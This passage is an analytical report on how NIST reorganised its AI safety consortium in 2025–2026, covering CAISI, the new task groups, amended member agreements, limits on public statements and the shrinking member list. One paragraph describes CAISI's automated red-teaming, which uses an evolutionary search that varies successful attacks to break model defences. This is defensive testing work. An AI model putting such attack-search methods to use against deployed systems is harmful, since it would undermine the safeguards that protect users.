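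In June 2025 the administration re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rescinding the order had not abolished the institute, but for a while it had looked likely to disappear. In February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) described the institute as effectively finished.

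A critical article in Tech Policy Press quoted the new centre's aims to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The writer saw this as a shift from international collaboration to "capture", but acknowledged that the old institute had also served American dominance.

Some of the old institute's work continued, mostly framed as national security. *NIST Artificial Intelligence Update*, a March 2026 presentation, describes how CAISI and other agencies assess models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities (NIST, 2026). CAISI also tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

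The consortium seems to have spent most of 2025 waiting. In December 2024, NIST expected to open applications to new members in 2025. It created a web page for them in December 2025 but did not invite applications until May 2026.

### The AI Action Plan and the new name

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended policy actions. More than 25 of them named NIST directly, according to NIST's presentation. One was for NIST to convene the "NIST AI Consortium" to establish a new measurement science that would promote the development of AI. NIST adopted that name for the consortium ten months later. Another was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework.

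NIST formally renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026. It said that the new name reflected broader goals, including investing in science that uses AI and promoting American AI systems, and that the consortium would concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption while continuing some of its previous work. In the accompanying Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) based the change on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan. The 2020 law predates both administrations' policies, so the order and the Action Plan better explain the timing of the change.

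FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treated the removal of "safety" from the consortium's name as part of a wider shift under Trump, after a similar change to the institute's name. The site, which covers technology in the federal government, also complained that it had never been clear, even before Trump's return, what the consortium was doing, because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since NIST did publish a short account of the December 2024 meeting, though that is not much for a partnership of nearly 300 organisations.

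A consortium meant to promote adoption could reasonably choose different tests from one meant to promote safety. For example, a hospital that wants to buy a tool for summarising patient notes needs to know how often the summaries are wrong, and has less use for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. The new structure allows both kinds of work.

### The six task groups

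Six task groups replaced the five working groups. NIST identified only the chemical and biological group as a restart of earlier consortium work, so the other matches in this table are based on similar subjects.

| Task group | Planned work | Closest earlier group |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for testing AI systems | Capability evaluations, in part |
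| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts | Generative AI risk management, in part |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifying and prioritising gaps in evaluation science | Capability evaluations |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks | Red-teaming, and safety and security, in part |
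| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | None directly |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Sharing methods for evaluating AI in these fields | Earlier chemical and biological work |

Evaluation is the part of the consortium's work that has most clearly continued. The TEVV group's standards are meant to help people check whether a system meets its design requirements and whether it is good enough for its intended use. A program that reads X-rays might meet its requirements for accuracy on images from new scanners but fail in a hospital with old ones.

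A "zero draft" is a thorough early version of a standard, written with outside contributors before a private standards body takes it over. NIST had already tried this method in a pilot project, and by March 2026 it had released outlines for two drafts, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models. The TEVV and documentation groups therefore seem to bring existing NIST projects into the consortium.

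The annotation group is also tied to NIST's existing Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which helps organisations evaluate their systems and the effects of using them. Annotation usually means having people label data, for example by marking each of a chatbot's answers as accurate or misleading.

BENGAL's partner is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The group aims to let analysts use large language models with confidence. NIST listed misinformation first among the group's subjects, less than a year after the White House had asked it to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. These actions may be less contradictory than they look, because an analyst who relies on a false summary has a practical problem regardless of the framework's wording.

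None of the six task groups has taken over the work on synthetic content, including labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. NIST still works on deepfakes through its Guardians of Forensic Evidence programme for forensic examiners and the courts. As of March, it planned to release the programme's first kit of tools, data and benchmarks in September 2026.

Red-teaming also no longer has its own group, although BENGAL covers vulnerability to attack. CAISI now does some red-teaming itself, with an automated system that measures how much effort it takes to break a model's defences. The system uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the most successful attempts, varies them and tries again. According to NIST, security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model withstands attackers who adapt. For example, a model that resists a fixed list of attacks may still fall to a slightly altered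 version of one.

NIST's 2023 invitation listed 17 areas of expertise it wanted from new members, and the application page it updated in October 2026 lists 11. The new list drops red-teaming and socio-technical methodologies but includes security vulnerabilities. The reorganisation therefore removed the separate group for red-teaming, the only consortium subject that Chawla's team had publicly taken up. Members of the team went to the red-teaming meeting in 2024.

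Notre Dame researchers have published work on the documentation group's subject, including BenchmarkCards. NIST plans to base the group's templates on existing best practices and community input, so NIST could draw on BenchmarkCards without Notre Dame's involvement. There is no public evidence that the researchers belong to the group.

### What existing members had to sign

Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they did have to accept the new terms. NIST was inconsistent about this at first. It said in the Federal Register notice that members "may be asked" to sign an amendment to their agreements, but in the announcement that they must. By late July NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements.

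Only someone with the legal authority to bind the organisation could sign. At a university, that is often an administrator rather than the professor leading the research. Each member also had to check that the draft named the right principal investigator. If it didn't, the member was not to sign until NIST had verified the new investigator and issued a corrected version.

Members could change the rest of the project team only through a separate amendment, after NIST had finished the current round. NIST required members to name every participant, so new people could not take part until NIST returned a fully signed amendment naming them. A doctoral student who joined a team in July 2026 might therefore have missed the first meetings after the relaunch.

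These rules may have affected Notre Dame, whose Lucy Family Institute changed directors on 30 June, about a month after the renaming. If Chawla was the principal investigator and kept that role, the university would not have needed a correction, but if the role passed to Abbasi, it should have obtained a revised draft before signing.

### Tighter limits on public statements

The 2023 membership agreement gave members an approved description of the consortium's work as promoting "trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use". The version NIST published in July 2026 refers instead to "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Security is narrower than trustworthiness. A bank's lending software could be perfectly protected against hackers and still unfairly turn down some applicants.

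The larger change is that the amended agreement limits members' public statements to the approved text. NIST's guidance states, "Any further public statements should not be made." NIST promised "appropriate action" against members that go further. Members may share official announcements on social media if NIST is the original source. A member who wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, whose staff coordinate its review with the public affairs office.

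NIST's guidance does not explain the restriction. One likely purpose is to stop companies from using membership as a marketing claim, since the approved text states that NIST does not evaluate or endorse products. But that purpose would not require restricting ordinary facts about who is doing the research. Several universities named their investigators and working groups in 2024, and a member that followed the 2026 guidance literally would need NIST's permission to do the same.

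The restriction also leaves outsiders more dependent on NIST for information. In its older FAQ, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent" and would help build a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". The 2026 application page has almost the same sentence without either phrase. On that page NIST also promised a complete list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes, but only to members.

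If Notre Dame has signed the amendment, its silence about the consortium since then is weak evidence that it has been inactive. The amendment's limit on statements appears to cover only the consortium, not the university's other AI research.

### Activity and wording since August 2026

In July NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. The word "resume" suggests the work had slowed or stopped, although NIST had described the research as ongoing in its May notice. NIST updated its application page and member list on 20 October, but neither mentions a meeting or result since the relaunch.

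The application page now invites organisations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". The wording follows Trump's executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* the next day.

Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the same legal definition as "AI", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The consortium's subject therefore did not change, even though in technical discussions superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability in nearly every field. The order exempts existing contracts, which probably include the membership agreements. NIST has also kept "AI" in the consortium's name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among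 federal agencies*, found that other agencies' websites also mix the two terms.

### The member list of October 2026

The list NIST updated on 20 October has 190 entries, including one federal agency. Duquesne University and the universities at Albany and Buffalo each appear twice, under different names or through a research centre, so the list covers about 187 separate organisations. In March, NIST said the consortium had more than 290 members. That figure may have been out of date, so some members could have left before then.

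The first list, which NIST (2024) published at the launch, had 22 members under the letter A. Only seven of them were still listed in October 2026, and the missing names include Accenture, the chipmaker AMD and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One organisation under A, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, joined after the launch.

Notre Dame is still on the list, as are Indiana University and Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab, the other two members from Indiana universities in the first group. Princeton, Stanford, the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Southern California are not on the list.

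The most obvious explanation for the shorter list is that NIST removed members that had not signed the amendment. If so, Notre Dame signed it. The timing fits, because NIST updated the list nearly three months after sending out the drafts. But NIST has not said what an organisation had to do to stay on the list. Some members may have withdrawn or stopped paying the fee before the amendment existed. The duplicate entries also suggest that NIST may have carried some names over from older records without checking them closely.

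Notre Dame has therefore probably signed the amendment, although a copy of it or a statement from NIST would be much better evidence. The list is even less informative about research, since it does not name principal investigators, project teams or task groups.
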